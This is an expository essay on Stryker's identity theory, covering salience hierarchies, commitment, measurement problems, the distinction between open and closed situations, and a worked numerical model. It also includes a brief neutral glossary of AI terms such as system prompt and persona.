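# Open and closed situations in identity theory: when a person's salience hierarchy predicts behavior, and what this suggests about AI personas

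## Roles, identities and the salience hierarchy

Identity theory, a theory in sociological social psychology, links the positions people hold in society, their sense of who they are, and what they do. The American sociologist Sheldon Stryker published a first version in a 1968 article on family research and a fuller one in his 1980 book *Symbolic Interactionism*. He proposed that a person has many identities at once (parent, nurse, friend, churchgoer), ranked by how likely each is to show in the person's conduct. Sociologists have since studied where the ranking comes from and how well it predicts what people do.

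The theory grew out of symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that goes back to the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who held that people learn who they are by coming to see themselves as others see them. The school's most influential figure in the decades before Stryker's book was Herbert Blumer. He believed that people build their conduct afresh in each encounter, so a sociologist can make sense of it afterwards but cannot predict it from a general theory. Stryker thought this went too far. Stets and Burke's *A Sociological Approach to Self and Identity* quotes his complaint that such a view tends to "dissolve structure in a solvent of subjective definitions". He thought some ways of defining a situation were plainly more probable than others. People mostly meet as holders of positions in families, firms and schools, and the positions usually outlast the people in them. Stryker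 reasoned that if the self reflects society, and society consists of many distinct positions, then the self should have many distinct parts too. William James had similarly argued in 1890 that a person has many selves, one for each set of people who know him in a particular way.

### Role and identity

A role is the set of expectations attached to a social position. In their handbook chapter *Identity Theory*, Stets and Serpe give the example of a student, whom others expect to attend classes, complete assignments, pass courses and earn a degree. These expectations exist before any particular student enrolls, and they apply equally to bored and keen students.

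An identity is the set of meanings and expectations of a role that a person has taken on as part of the self. Two people can hold the same role but have different identities in it. Stets and Burke describe one student who sees herself as "academic" and so takes notes and passes exams, and another who sees himself as "sociable" and confirms that identity at parties.

Roles also come in pairs. A teacher needs a student, and a husband needs a wife or another husband, so a person can act on an identity only if someone else plays the matching role. Stets and Burke call the partner's side the counter-identity. The identities a person can act on at a given moment therefore depend partly on who else is present.

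Social scientists use the word "identity" in different ways, which causes confusion. Some mean the culture of a people, and others mean a person's identification with a group or category. In *The Past, Present, and Future of an Identity Theory*, Stryker and Burke (2000) use the word only for parts of a self made up of the meanings people attach to their roles. Identity theorists have since loosened that restriction. In a chapter of *Advances in Group Processes*, edited by Thye, Kalkhoff and Lawler (2025), Stets and Burke list four kinds: role identities, group identities (a member of this softball team), categorical identities (a woman, an African American) and person identities (a moral or a dominant individual). Identity theory first covered role identities, and Stryker's argument about choice is easiest to follow for them.

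### The free afternoon

Stryker framed his problem by asking why one father spends a free afternoon taking his children to the zoo while another spends it playing golf with his friends. Suppose both men have children who would enjoy the zoo and friends who would enjoy the golf, and both know what people expect of a father and of a friend. Neither ignorance of the role nor lack of opportunity can then account for the difference, so Stryker looked for an explanation in how the two men had organized their identities.

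The question depends on the afternoon being free. If the first man's employer had called him in to deal with a burst pipe, he would probably have gone, and an observer watching him work would have learned almost nothing about how his identity as a father compares with his identity as a friend. The same is true of a man whose custody agreement gives him the children that day.

Stryker wanted to explain role choice, or why a person meets the expectations of one role rather than another when both are possible. The ranking of a man's identities is not meant to explain his behavior in general, such as why he stops at a red light or whether he will lose his temper at the zoo. *Identity Theory* (Frederick, 2014), which restates the theory as a list of formal propositions, includes this restriction in the conditions under which the theory applies. One condition is that the person has multiple roles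 to choose from. Another is that people agree on the duties and rights that go with a position, since otherwise nobody could say which role an act belongs to.

Frederick's list includes two propositions about performance rather than choice: the more salient an identity, the more closely a person's performance will match what others expect of the role, and the more it will reflect generally shared norms and values. Both hold only under the same conditions. How people behave once an identity is active is mostly the subject of a second branch of identity theory. Peter Burke developed this branch, which treats behavior as people's effort to keep the way others seem to see them in line with the way they see themselves.

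Stryker's 1968 article gives a second example with higher stakes, which is retold in *Identity Theory* (Desrochers, Andreassi and Thompson, 2004), an overview for management scholars. A former mayor of New York announced that he would not run for another term because he wanted to stay on good terms with his sons, and some people did not believe him. Stryker suggested that the doubters probably ranked family low among their own identities. That is a guess, and they may have doubted him simply because politicians often cite their families when they leave office for other reasons. But the example shows the kind of decision Stryker had in mind, since the mayor could choose to run or not run, and either choice would have met the expectations of a role he held.

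### Salience and commitment

Stryker calls an identity's standing in this competition its salience, meaning how likely a person is to act on that identity across situations. A person's identities ranked by salience make up the salience hierarchy. Salience describes a tendency over many occasions, so a father with a highly salient parent identity may still play golf this Saturday. By contrast, in social identity theory, a separate theory about group membership, "salience" means that an identity is active right now.

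According to Frederick's propositions, a person with a salient identity is more inclined to see a situation as a chance to perform the role, and also looks for such chances. The first father sees an empty Saturday as a day for the children before anyone suggests it, and he may have kept it empty for that reason. Stets and Serpe describe a man who, while giving a talk at a professional meeting on a subject unrelated to families, mentions without being asked that he has just become a grandfather. The occasion called for his professional identity, and he acted on it, but he also acted on his grandparent identity because it stands high in his hierarchy.

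Where does the ranking come from? Stryker's answer was social and not psychological, or at least social first. He traced salience to commitment, by which he meant the number and depth of the social ties that depend on holding an identity. This is not the everyday sense of the word. A man can be devoted to the cello and have no commitment to being a cellist in Stryker's sense, if he plays alone and nobody would drop out of his life were he to stop. (Burke's branch of the theory uses "commitment" differently again, for how hard a person works to have an identity confirmed.)

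Commitment has two dimensions. The first is how many people someone deals with through an identity, and how often. The second is how strong those ties are. Suppose the first father knows most of his friends through his children's school, coaches a team on which his daughter plays, and spends his holidays with his wife's family. If he stopped acting as a father, most of these relationships would weaken or end. The second father met his closest friends at the golf club and sees them nowhere else. Each man's relationships depend more on one identity than on the other, which gives him a reason to maintain that identity.

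Commitment thus affects salience, and salience affects which role a person chooses. Frederick adds some detail on how commitment affects salience. Part of the effect passes through evaluation. People whose relationships rest on an identity come to value it more, which makes it more salient. The effect also depends on how much of a person's network rests on that identity relative to the others he might hold. A golfer with twenty golfing friends may still rank fatherhood higher if forty people know him chiefly as a father. Salience also spreads among role partners. If a man's golfing friends take golf very seriously, his own golfing identity should become more salient than it would among people who play twice a year.

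Commitment and salience may each influence the other. If people with a salient identity seek out occasions to act on it, they will meet others there and form more ties through that identity, so salience would raise commitment. A survey that measured both on a single day could not separate the two effects. Stryker gave priority to social structure because people are born into relationships they did not choose. That is a reasonable starting point, but it settles little about identities people choose as adults, such as when someone takes up golf at forty.

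### How researchers measure them

Researchers can't follow a person through every situation and count which identities come up, so they ask. In the standard measure, as Stets and Serpe report it, respondents imagine meeting several people for the first time, such as a co-worker, a friend and a member of the opposite sex. For each one, they rate how certain they are that they would tell the person about a particular identity, from "almost certainly would not" to "almost certainly would". Ratings closer to "almost certainly would" indicate a more salient identity.

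If salience is the likelihood of acting on an identity, the claim that people act on their salient identities risks being true by definition. Desrochers and colleagues mention that an anonymous reviewer of their article called the theory tautological, and that they could find no published critique that made the case. Asking people what they would tell a new acquaintance about themselves partly avoids this problem, because telling a stranger that one has children is a different act from giving up an afternoon for them, and the first may or may not predict the second. One weakness of the measure is that people bring up their jobs with strangers partly because strangers ask about jobs. The question also describes an encounter where the speaker can mention almost anything, so it measures what people volunteer when nothing in particular is required of them.

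Other researchers have had respondents rank their roles, as Stryker and Richard Serpe did in a 1982 survey of religious identity. Ranking yields a hierarchy directly, but it also forces an order on people who may not have one. Someone may be equally ready to act as a parent and as a lawyer, and a ranking would not show that. Desrochers and colleagues take this objection from earlier work on role balance.

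Stets and Serpe list six questions for measuring commitment. Three concern the extent of the ties: how often respondents do things with others in connection with the identity, how much time they spend on it, and how much money they spend on it. The other three concern depth: how close respondents are to these people, how important these people are to them, and how much they would miss them. In an earlier version, respondents reported how many of the people important to them they would lose touch with if they gave up the activity, which is closer to Stryker's idea of what a person stands to lose.

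Salience differs from prominence, which is how important an identity is to the person, whether or not he or she acts on it. A woman may think of herself as a painter before anything else but hardly ever paint, because her job and her children take up the week. Her painter identity is prominent but not very salient. Stryker and Serpe compared the two in 1994 and found that they often, but not always, go together. Academic identities, for instance, were salient without being central to how people saw themselves. Many studies still conflate the two. Desrochers and colleagues note that some researchers measure "salience" by asking which identity matters most to the respondent, which measures prominence.

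### Three terms from artificial intelligence

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, and today's chatbots run on such models. Developers usually train the model further, until its replies read like those of a helpful and polite assistant. That assistant character is the model's default persona, which it shows when no other role is specified. A company that builds a product on a model normally places its own text, called the system prompt, before the customer's first message. The system prompt sets the model's task, rules or role, and the customer usually does not see it. For example, the system prompt for an airline's customer chat might tell the model to answer only questions about bookings and to call itself Clara. A role-play instruction is a request that the model speak as a given character, such as a ship's captain or a strict job interviewer.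 The company can put one in the system prompt, or a user can type one during a conversation.

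## What makes a situation open or closed

Identity theorists call a situation "closed" when it gives people little choice about which identities to act on, and "open" when it gives them more. A father's free afternoon is open, but it becomes closed if his employer calls him in to fix a burst pipe. Richard Serpe, who worked with Stryker for decades, used the terms in a 1987 study of first-year college students, and the two men returned to the idea in joint articles. Stets and Serpe, who describe closed social structures this way, give prisons, the military, cults and mental hospitals as examples.

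People spend months or years in all of these settings, whereas Stryker asked about a single afternoon. The terms can also describe a single occasion, if the two time scales are kept separate. An occasion is open if a person can act on any of several identities with acceptable consequences, and closed if the person has little or no choice of which identity to act on. A barracks is closed because most of the hours spent there are closed, but a soldier who lives there may still have an open Sunday.

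Anyone who wants a more exact definition has to piece it together. Markovsky and Frederick (2020) checked the theory's core terms for clarity and consistency in *Identity Theory: Analysis and Reconstruction* and reported significant gaps and ambiguities. Stets, Burke and colleagues (2020) replied in *Getting Identity Theory (IT) Right* with definitions, propositions and scope conditions, and objected that the critics had not understood the full theory, which was scattered across hundreds of publications. Markovsky and Frederick answered in *Where Is "IT" (Identity Theory)?* (2020) that this scattering was exactly their point.

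Frederick's condition for openness about multiple roles could mean either that a person holds several roles or that he can choose among them. A man in solitary confinement is still a father and a carpenter, so he meets the condition in the first sense, but he may not meet it in the second.

### Four meanings of "open"

People might call a situation open because the person in it holds several relevant identities, because the norms allow more than one, because stepping out of the expected role has few consequences, or because nobody is sure which role to expect. These conditions often occur together, but they don't have to.

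Suppose a company holds a summer picnic and invites its employees' families. Ana, an accountant, has two small children, plays on the company soccer team and represents her colleagues in the union. Ben, another accountant, has just moved to the city alone and hasn't joined any groups. The norms are the same for both, and neither would suffer for leaving the accountants' table. But Ana has four identities she could act on at the picnic and Ben has only one, so if he talks about invoices all afternoon, an observer learns nothing about how he ranks his identities.

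People can also lose something by doing what the norms allow, or break a norm and lose almost nothing. Everyone may agree that parents are free to spend the picnic with their children, but if the manager who decides on promotions remembers who stayed to talk to the clients, Ana hurts her chances of promotion by acting as a mother. Or suppose that by custom nobody discusses pay at the picnic, but Ana has already accepted a job elsewhere. If she brings up pay as the union representative, she breaks the norm with almost no consequences for herself.

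Nor does uncertainty about the expected role make a situation open. If the firm has never held a picnic before, guests may not know whether it is a party or work. A guest who treats it as a party and guesses wrong may hear about it at his next review, and a nervous guest will probably watch the others and copy them. At a picnic with a long tradition, by contrast, guests may know exactly what people expect of them, and know that it includes a choice between children, teammates and colleagues. (Psychologists who write about "strong" and "weak" situations are mostly concerned with how clear the expectations are, so their distinction overlaps with this one but is not the same.)

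Of the four factors, what a person could lose by acting on an identity matters most for Stryker's argument. Holding several identities is a precondition. Norms matter largely because people penalize those who break them, although many people also follow norms when nobody is watching. Uncertainty makes the potential loss harder to estimate.

Whether a situation is open also depends on who decides what loss is acceptable. If the person concerned decides, a devoted father may find it acceptable to walk away from the burst pipe, while a less devoted one may not. The same phone call would then create an open situation for one man and a closed one for the other, purely because they rank fatherhood differently. No evidence could then count against the theory, because its defenders could call a situation open whenever a man acted on his most salient identity and closed whenever he did not. Researchers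 can avoid this by setting the threshold before they see what anyone does and without reference to the person's own ranking, for instance by using what most people in the same job would be willing to lose.

The difficulty of switching identities also depends on the direction. The sociologist Peggy Thoits, whose work Stets and Serpe describe, separates obligatory role identities, such as student, worker, spouse and parent, from voluntary ones, such as triathlete, gourmet cook or choir member. People can abandon a voluntary identity when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, but they cannot easily leave an obligatory one. Thoits wanted to explain why some combinations of identities cause distress, but her distinction also helps explain single occasions. A woman at choir practice can leave when her son's school calls, but if she is waiting with him in an emergency room, she can't very well leave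 for choir practice. She holds the same two identities on both evenings, but she has little choice between them in the emergency room.

### Choosing a role and shaping it

In his 1980 book, Stryker recognized more than one kind of freedom. He wrote that people may have "some choice in whether or not to perform a role", and that they may also be able to reject the expectations that come with a position or modify the performance (cited in Clagett, 1988, *Theoretical Consideration of Integrating Social Structure into Symbolic Interactionism*).

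Modifying how one performs a role is different from choosing the role. A flight attendant has to give the safety briefing, but she can give it in a monotone or with jokes. The sociologist Ralph Turner called this role-making and thought older role theory had paid too little attention to it. Clagett notes that the expectations attached to a role almost always leave some flexibility. McCall and Simmons, whose version of identity theory ranks identities by prominence, distinguished a conventional side of each role identity from an idiosyncratic side. According to Stets and Burke, McCall and Simmons held that the proportions of the two vary between people and between one person's identities.

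A closed situation can leave a person a lot of latitude in how they perform a role. A teacher in front of thirty pupils can hardly be anything but a teacher for that hour, yet she can be strict, funny or distracted. An open situation can also leave little latitude. A man may be free to spend Sunday morning either serving at Mass or refereeing a youth soccer match, but have very little say in how he does either. His salience hierarchy should help predict which he chooses, whereas the teacher's should not help predict whether she tells jokes, unless the jokes express some other identity.

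That exception is awkward because people often act on several identities at once. Stets and Burke (2000) say in *Identity Theory and Social Identity Theory* that people always occupy a role and belong to a group at the same time, and that both affect what they do. They associate constraint with role and group identities, and choice with person identities, which are the traits people see as distinctively their own. Stets and Serpe describe a school pep rally where everyone joins in the chant. The class president may lead it because of her role, and someone who sees himself as aggressive may be rowdier than the rest.

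The rally is fairly closed with respect to roles, since a student there can do little except support the school, but it leaves more room for person identities. Stryker's argument about role choice therefore applies to it only weakly. No two students behave quite alike, but if every difference in style counted as evidence of choice, almost any situation would count as open.

### What people believe they can do

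A person may also be wrong about how much choice a situation allows. The early American sociologist W. I. Thomas is famous for the idea that situations have real consequences if people define them as real. But Serpe and Stryker (2011) point out in *The Symbolic Interactionist Perspective and Identity Theory* that Thomas also thought sociologists had to consider the verifiable facts of a situation together with people's definitions of it. Serpe and Stryker likewise say that social class affects people whether or not they understand that it does.

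A person's beliefs about what they are free to do probably predict their choice better than the facts do, at least the first time. A soldier whose regiment grants leave for the birth of a child will probably stay at his post if he has never heard of the rule. An employee may believe that nobody minds if she leaves early for her daughter's concert, and learn later that somebody did. The facts affect what happens to her afterward, and after a few such experiences her beliefs will be closer to them.

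Openness is hard to measure by survey because people's reports of how free they felt partly depend on salience. People with a salient identity are quicker to notice chances to act on it. A father who always looks for time with his children may remember a gap in his working day that a colleague with the same schedule never noticed. If researchers then found that salience predicted behavior better among people who felt free, the result could partly reflect how they measured freedom. Ratings by outsiders who know the setting would avoid this problem, though outsiders may overlook constraints that are familiar to the people in it.

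### What narrows the choice

Stets and Serpe suggest four features of a situation that may affect which identity people act on: the presence of many people whose ties to one another rest on a particular identity, the presence of someone who strongly exemplifies an identity, the power of other people, and the norms of the situation. They offer these as topics for research.

In one of their examples, a guest at a party sees that a friend is about to drive home drunk. The guest thinks of himself as a moral person, and acting on that identity would mean taking the friend home. If the other partygoers urge him to stay and enjoy himself, he may act on a more self-interested identity. If someone he regards as a moral example is there, he may be more likely to take the friend home.

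Neither influence clearly closes the situation. The guest can still pick up the car keys, and at worst people will call him a bore. The moral example has no penalty and simply brings an identity to mind. The power of others is different, because leaving may have consequences if the host is the guest's employer and tells him to stay. Ties seem to work in both ways, by bringing an identity to mind and by attaching consequences to ignoring it. At a family reunion, thirty relatives treat a man as a nephew or a cousin, which keeps reminding him of that identity, and he would offend them if he spent the day answering work emails.

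The list mixes features that make a role harder to perform with features that draw attention to one. Someone may rank an identity at the top of their salience hierarchy and still not act on it because the role is too hard to perform, but someone who needs a reminder to act on an identity probably doesn't rank it very high.

All four features also involve other people. Serpe and Stryker give a somewhat different list of constraints on how people construct their social lives: the objective characteristics of the world they live in, what they and others have constructed before, pressure from those they interact with, and habit. Habit can narrow a person's choices even when no one else is involved. A man who has played golf every Saturday for twenty years may not consider going to the zoo, although nobody would object if he went. It is debatable whether to call his Saturday closed, but he would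 lose little by doing something else, so by the definition used here it is open, even though he doesn't use the choice he has.

A situation can also block one identity without imposing another. Stets and Serpe treat this separately from a situation that imposes a particular identity. For example, some students who move away to college cannot rebuild the relationships on which an identity depended. A student who led a youth group at home may have no group to lead on campus, but his evening is still open because he can choose among being a roommate, an athlete and a boyfriend.

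### A funeral, a prison and a company lawyer

A funeral is less closed than it looks, because its rules govern conduct much more than identity. People know to dress soberly, speak quietly and stay until the end. But a man at the funeral of a colleague who was also his cousin can sit with the family or with the people from the office, and offer his condolences as a relative or as a colleague. He cannot act as a salesman, even if some of the mourners are potential customers. The funeral thus excludes many identities and leaves him a choice among a few. The widow has much less choice, because everyone present treats her as the widow, so the same funeral can be more closed for one person than for another.

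Prison comes closer to the definition of a closed situation. A prisoner may still be a father, a carpenter and a Baptist, but his children and customers are elsewhere, the staff decide his timetable, and he cannot leave. Stets and Serpe report a study by Asencio and Burke of people held in a southern California correctional facility. The researchers had expected that prisoners who did not see themselves as criminals, but were seen that way by others, would push back by behaving differently. Instead, the prisoners at first took on the label, even after the researchers allowed for how long each person had been inside. A possible explanation is that they lacked the power or resources to resist. That fits the idea of a closed setting, but the finding concerns what people come to believe about themselves, and it does not show that prisoners had no choice of role on a given day. A man can still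 act as a father during a visit or as a Baptist in the chapel.

Cults are on the same list as prisons, though many don't physically confine their members. Members often stay because their friends, their income and perhaps their marriage depend on belonging. Serpe and Stryker describe a study by the sociologist William Kornhauser of leaders in a radical movement who had clear evidence that its goals were out of reach. Leaders tended to stay if their spouses were involved, their social lives revolved around other members and their income depended on the movement, while those whom other relationships had drawn away tended to leave.

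Serpe and Stryker use the study to explain commitment, and it fits well. But it also complicates the distinction between open and closed situations, because ties that depend on an identity are supposed to make it more salient, and they also make it harder to act on anything else. A member who spends every evening on the movement may do so because the identity ranks high, because he would lose everyone he knows if he stopped, or both. A researcher could not determine which by counting his ties.

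The company lawyer is harder to classify than either the mourner or the prisoner. The legal scholar Cassandra Robertson, whose 2009 argument Stets and Serpe summarize, asked why lawyers who defend corporations and government agencies in scandals sometimes fail to notice their own bias. A lawyer on a company's staff is both a legal adviser who should give sound and independent advice and an employee who wants the company to do well. Robertson argued that when the employee identity is more salient, the lawyer promotes the company's goals under the guise of legal advice.

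Suppose this lawyer has to write a memo on whether the company must disclose a defect in one of its products. She holds both identities, both are legitimate in that office, and acting on either is risky. If she recommends disclosure, she may anger the executives who set her salary, and if she bends the law to please them, she may eventually lose her license. It may also be unclear, even to her, which role she has chosen, since a memo that finds no duty to disclose could be honest legal advice or loyalty to the company.

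By the earlier definition, the memo is an open situation only if she could live with the consequences of either choice. A senior lawyer with savings and a good reputation probably could, but a junior one with a mortgage might not be able to. In that case, her bias would be better evidence of the company's power over her than of her salience hierarchy. The right remedy also depends on which explanation is correct. Robertson advised lawyers to avoid holding both roles and to raise the salience of the lawyer identity by spending more time in it and forming ties with other lawyers. If the problem is mainly that executives can dismiss her, changing who has that power would help more.

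People in her position don't always pick one identity over the other, either. In three studies, Jones and Hynie asked participants about conflicts between pairs of their identities and measured four ways of handling such conflicts: integrating the two identities, choosing one over the other, avoiding both, or going by what fits the people and the situation. The lawyer might integrate her identities by writing a memo that satisfies both roles, or avoid both by handing the question to an outside firm. She might also speak as an employee in budget meetings and as a lawyer in front of regulators, in which case her choice depends mostly on the setting. Of the four, only the second, choosing one identity over the other, closely matches what Stryker meant by role choice.

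### Can people always refuse?

One could object that no situation is really closed. Soldiers desert, prisoners go on hunger strike, and a mourner can walk out of a funeral. If people can always refuse a role, then calling a situation closed just means that most people in it do as others expect, and that is what the theory was supposed to explain.

The objection is right that, short of physical force, nearly every situation leaves some way to refuse. But it treats any possibility of refusal as a free choice, and a soldier who would face a court-martial for deserting is much less free than a father deciding how to spend his Saturday. Identity theorists have mostly thought of constraint as a matter of degree. Serpe and Stryker expect social life to be partly made afresh by the people in it and partly determined by structure, and they think theory should specify the conditions that lead to more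 of one or the other. Stryker took up this question in a 1994 essay, which they describe as dealing with when structures "facilitate or constrain freedom of action in social life".

I think the appeal to degrees works, but until someone measures how open a situation is, a defender of the theory can explain any failed prediction by saying that the situation was not open enough. Stets and Burke suggest that researchers could still investigate how far people face structural constraints or have some choice. One rough measure would be what happened to the last few people who refused. The mourner who walked out may have had to write an apology, an employee who ignored the call about the burst pipe may have lost his job, and a deserter may have gone to prison.

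## Why salience should matter most when several roles are possible

According to Stets and Burke, Stryker's 1968 article already tied the salience hierarchy to situations in which more than one role may be appropriate. The argument for that restriction has four premises:

1. People hold several identities and rank them differently.
2. In any situation, people can act on some of their identities at little cost, and on others only at a high cost.
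3. People seldom act on an identity when doing so is costly.
4. Among the identities they can act on cheaply, people are more likely to act on the more salient ones.

Differences in salience therefore lead to differences in role choice mainly when people can easily act on more than one identity. If everyone in a meeting can easily act on only one identity, nearly all of them will act on it, wherever it ranks in their hierarchies.

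The argument holds only if people rank their identities differently. Suppose every father in a town ranked fatherhood first and spent his free Saturday at the zoo. Their hierarchies would explain why they went, but a survey would find no correlation between salience and zoo visits, because there would be no fathers who ranked golf first and played it instead.

It is less obvious that people seldom act on an identity when they would face serious consequences for it. Salience is a tendency across situations, so people should sometimes act on a very salient identity even where it is unwelcome. A mother whose child falls ill may walk out of a meeting that everyone else regards as compulsory. If people did this often, salience would predict behavior in closed situations too. How often they do it has to be found by observation, because it doesn't follow from the definition of salience.

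Cues also affect which identity a person acts on, even when several would be easy to act on. Stets and Serpe describe a woman who talks to her children over dinner as their mother until the conversation turns to a medical problem, when she may start talking as a physician. She isn't forced to switch, and we can infer little from the switch about how she ranks the two identities. Salience should therefore make a person more likely to choose an identity, but not certain to.

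### A worked example

A small numerical model shows how salience and situation might combine. It is only an illustration and not a formula of Stryker's. Give each of a person's identities a salience weight. Then give each identity an admission weight for the situation, from 0 (nobody can act on it there) to 1 (people can act on it freely). The chance that the person acts on a particular identity is:

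chance = (its salience × its admission) ÷ (the sum of salience × admission over all the person's identities)

Ann's salience weights are 5 for parent, 3 for worker and 2 for friend. Bob's are 2, 3 and 5. On a free afternoon, all the admission weights are 1, so Ann's chance of acting as a parent is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.50, and Bob's is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20. In a work meeting, the worker identity keeps an admission weight of 1, but the other two drop to 0.02. Ann's chance of acting as a parent is then 0.1 ÷ 3.14, or about 0.03, and Bob's is 0.04 ÷ 3.14, or about 0.01. Both act as workers about 96% of the time.

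Many situations fall somewhere in between, such as an office party or a slow day at work:

| Admission weight of parent and friend | Ann acts as a parent | Bob acts as a parent | Gap between them | Each acts as a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free afternoon) | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 30% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 15% | 23 points | 46% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 9% | 14 points | 68% |
| 0.02 (work meeting) | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 96% |

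The gap between Ann and Bob narrows gradually as the admission weights fall, and the situation does not suddenly become closed at any weight. Halving the weights from 1 to 0.5 leaves most of the gap.

Ann is two and a half times as likely as Bob to act as a parent both on the free afternoon and in the meeting, but the gap in percentage points almost disappears in the meeting. Over a thousand meetings, she would act as a parent about 32 times and he about 13 times, so someone who observed enough meetings could still detect the difference in their hierarchies. If the model is roughly right, "salience predicts little in closed situations" means that salience makes little difference to what people do on a given occasion. A researcher who compared ratios could conclude from the same data that openness has no effect.

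Closed situations also hide an identity's low rank. Suppose Carla's weights are 5 for parent, 4 for friend and 1 for worker. She acts as a worker on 10% of free afternoons but in about 85% of meetings. A manager who saw her only in meetings could easily take her for a devoted employee.

If Ann's parent weight rises from 5 to 100, she acts as a parent about 95% of the time on a free afternoon and about 40% of the time even in the meeting. So a situation that is closed for most people may not keep someone with an extremely salient identity from acting on it. The meeting's admission weights are the same for everyone, so researchers can still measure how open the meeting is without looking at Ann's hierarchy.

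They do have to measure it, though. Ann would also act as a parent in about 40% of meetings if her parent weight stayed at 5 and the firm were lenient, with an admission weight of 0.4 for parents. The chance depends only on salience multiplied by admission, so watching Ann alone cannot show whether her salience is higher or the firm is more lenient. Watching Bob would help, because he would act as a parent in about 21% of meetings in the lenient firm, compared with 1% in the strict one.

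### Identities that do not compete

The formula selects only one identity on each occasion, which is often unrealistic. *Relationships Among Multiple Identities* (Burke, 2001) discusses people who have several identities active at once and try to live up to all of them with the same behavior. How hard this is depends on whether the identities have shared, unrelated, or opposed meanings.

Burke's example of shared meanings is a married person with children who thinks that a good spouse and a good parent both provide material support. Taking a well-paid job serves both identities. Suppose two women take such a job, one who ranks spouse above parent and one who ranks parent above spouse. Both were free to refuse it, but they acted the same way despite their different rankings. So for salience to predict conduct, the situation must be open and the available identities must call for different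 acts.

Even identities with unrelated meanings can compete for time. Burke mentions people who lead a group's work and also look after its mood. The two tasks are compatible, but time spent on the agenda can't be spent calming a quarrel. In Stryker's example, a man with a free afternoon can take his children to the zoo or play golf with his friends. Being a good father doesn't conflict with being a good friend, but the afternoon is too short for both outings. He can avoid the choice by inviting his golfing friends and their children to the zoo.

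Identities with opposed meanings cause more trouble, because living up to one means falling short in the other. Burke expects the person to feel distress and then change what one or both identities mean to them, how salient one of them is, how committed they are to it, or which situations they enter. He expects such conflicts to diminish over time, until most of a person's identities are at least independent of one another.

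*The structure of identity facilitation and interference* likewise treats identities as a network in which they can help or hinder one another. If so, giving each identity a separate weight is a simplification, because Ann's chance of acting as a parent would depend partly on whether her friends also have children.

### Is the claim circular?

The fourth premise, that people favor their more salient identities, may be true by definition, since Stryker defines salience as the likelihood of acting on an identity. If so, no survey could support or refute it.

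One reply is that the likelihood in the definition covers many situations, while the prediction concerns a particular one. Stets and Burke distinguish salience in this sense from activation, which is when a person acts on an identity on some occasion. A baseball player's batting average is also just a record of hits, but it helps predict next season's hits because batting isn't pure luck. In the same way, a man's past choices between his children and his friends would help predict his next choice only if he had a stable tendency either way. Researchers can check whether people have such tendencies and whether these carry over from one kind of situation to another.

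The reply works only if salience covers many situations, and not everyone reads the definition that way. *Chronic and contextual identity salience* (2024) reads early identity theory as defining salience by the probability that someone will perform an identity "within a particular context or situation", and describes this as behavioral and driven by momentary factors. On that reading the objection succeeds, because if the salience of Ann's parent identity in Tuesday's meeting is her chance of acting as a parent in that meeting, it cannot also explain that chance. The article presents a new questionnaire that treats lasting salience and salience in a context as two dimensions, which would at least stop researchers from using one word for both.

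Frederick avoids the problem differently. His list of terms defines salience as the psychological prominence or conspicuousness of a concept, without mentioning behavior, so any link between salience and behavior is an empirical claim. But this definition moves salience closer to what other identity theorists call prominence, and it drops what was distinctive about Stryker's idea.

Another reply is that researchers have measured salience separately from behavior. In their 1982 religion survey, as Stets and Burke describe it, Stryker and Serpe had people rank their roles and asked separately how many hours they spent on religious activities in an average week. In a 1985 study of blood donors, the sociologist Peter Callero measured the salience of the donor identity separately from the number of donations in six months. Someone could rank "blood donor" high and never give blood, so either study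 could have found no relationship.

*Identity Salience and Psychological Centrality* (Stryker and Serpe, 1994) compared salience with prominence. In the student roles where the two were independent of each other, both predicted how much time students spent in the role. If the salience questions had just been an indirect measure of how students spent their time, prominence should have added little to the prediction.

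Measures can overlap even when they use separate questions. The usual measure of commitment includes time, so if a study measures behavior by time in the role, part of the link between commitment and behavior comes from counting time in both. This affects the first half of Stryker's theory, in which commitment leads to salience, more than the claim about salience and choice. A study that predicted donations or zoo visits would not have this problem.

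Measured salience also depends on which situations a researcher counts, because how often people act on an identity mostly reflects where they have to be. Suppose Ann spends 80% of her occasions in work meetings and 20% on free afternoons, with her original weights of 5, 3 and 2. She would act as a worker about 82% of the time and as a parent about 13% of the time. A researcher who equated salience with these frequencies would rank worker far above parent, even though she prefers to act as a parent whenever she has the choice.

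Researchers can get around this by putting everyone in the same imagined situation, as when they ask what people would tell a new acquaintance. They can also measure behavior that is mostly voluntary. Hours spent on religious activities are a reasonable measure for most adults, but hours spent at work would be a poor one because an employment contract often fixes them.

So the claim is not circular if researchers measure salience in one setting and conduct in another, but it still explains less than it may seem to. Saying that a man took his children to the zoo because he tends to act as a father is a bit like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. Stryker's fuller explanation is that the man's friendships and family ties depend on his being a father. That part of the theory could be wrong even if salience perfectly predicted how he spent his weekends.

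### People choose and change their situations

People choose many of their situations and change them once they are there, and their salience hierarchies probably influence both the choices and the changes. The four premises leave this out and treat the situation as given.

Stets and Serpe take the new grandfather's remark during his professional talk as a sign that his grandparent identity is highly salient. That is plausible, but a single remark is weak evidence. A first grandchild is news, and people share news for a few weeks even when it will never matter much to them. Still bringing up the child two years later would be stronger evidence.

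The example also shows that a situation can be more closed to some acts than to others. Mentioning a grandchild takes ten seconds and may warm up the audience. Leaving the podium to call the baby's mother would embarrass the speaker and annoy the organizers. In the model, the talk has a high admission weight for family remarks and a very low one for family errands. Salience could therefore predict what speakers mention in passing but almost nothing about whether they finish their talks.

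Sometimes a person's act changes which roles are possible afterward. Once the speaker has mentioned his grandchild, a listener may ask about the baby over coffee, and the two may then talk as grandparents. Stets and Burke describe this as invoking an identity and so creating a new situation. They cite Serpe and Stryker's finding that first-year college students tended to decorate their rooms as they had at home, which reminded them and their visitors of who they were. A student who covers a wall with swimming medals makes it easier to act as a swimmer in that room, because visitors will ask about swimming.

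In Stets and Burke's account, highly salient identities depend less on cues from the situation. Ann may have her free afternoon only because she turned down a Saturday shift. A study of free afternoons alone would miss that choice and underestimate how much her salience hierarchy matters.

When people choose which situations to enter, salience can also seem to matter where it doesn't. Suppose a firm holds voluntary Saturday meetings in which everyone has to behave as a worker. Employees with a salient worker identity are more likely to come, but the most and least devoted employees behave alike once they are there. Salience affects only the earlier decision to attend, which is an open situation. A survey of the whole staff would still show that worker salience predicts spending Saturday as a worker, and someone might wrongly conclude that salience matters even in closed situations.

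Researchers therefore need to distinguish the decision to enter a situation from conduct inside it. A woman who enlists in the army may choose freely among several identities, but she then spends four years with few choices. Her salience hierarchy may help explain why she enlisted, but not why she attends roll call.

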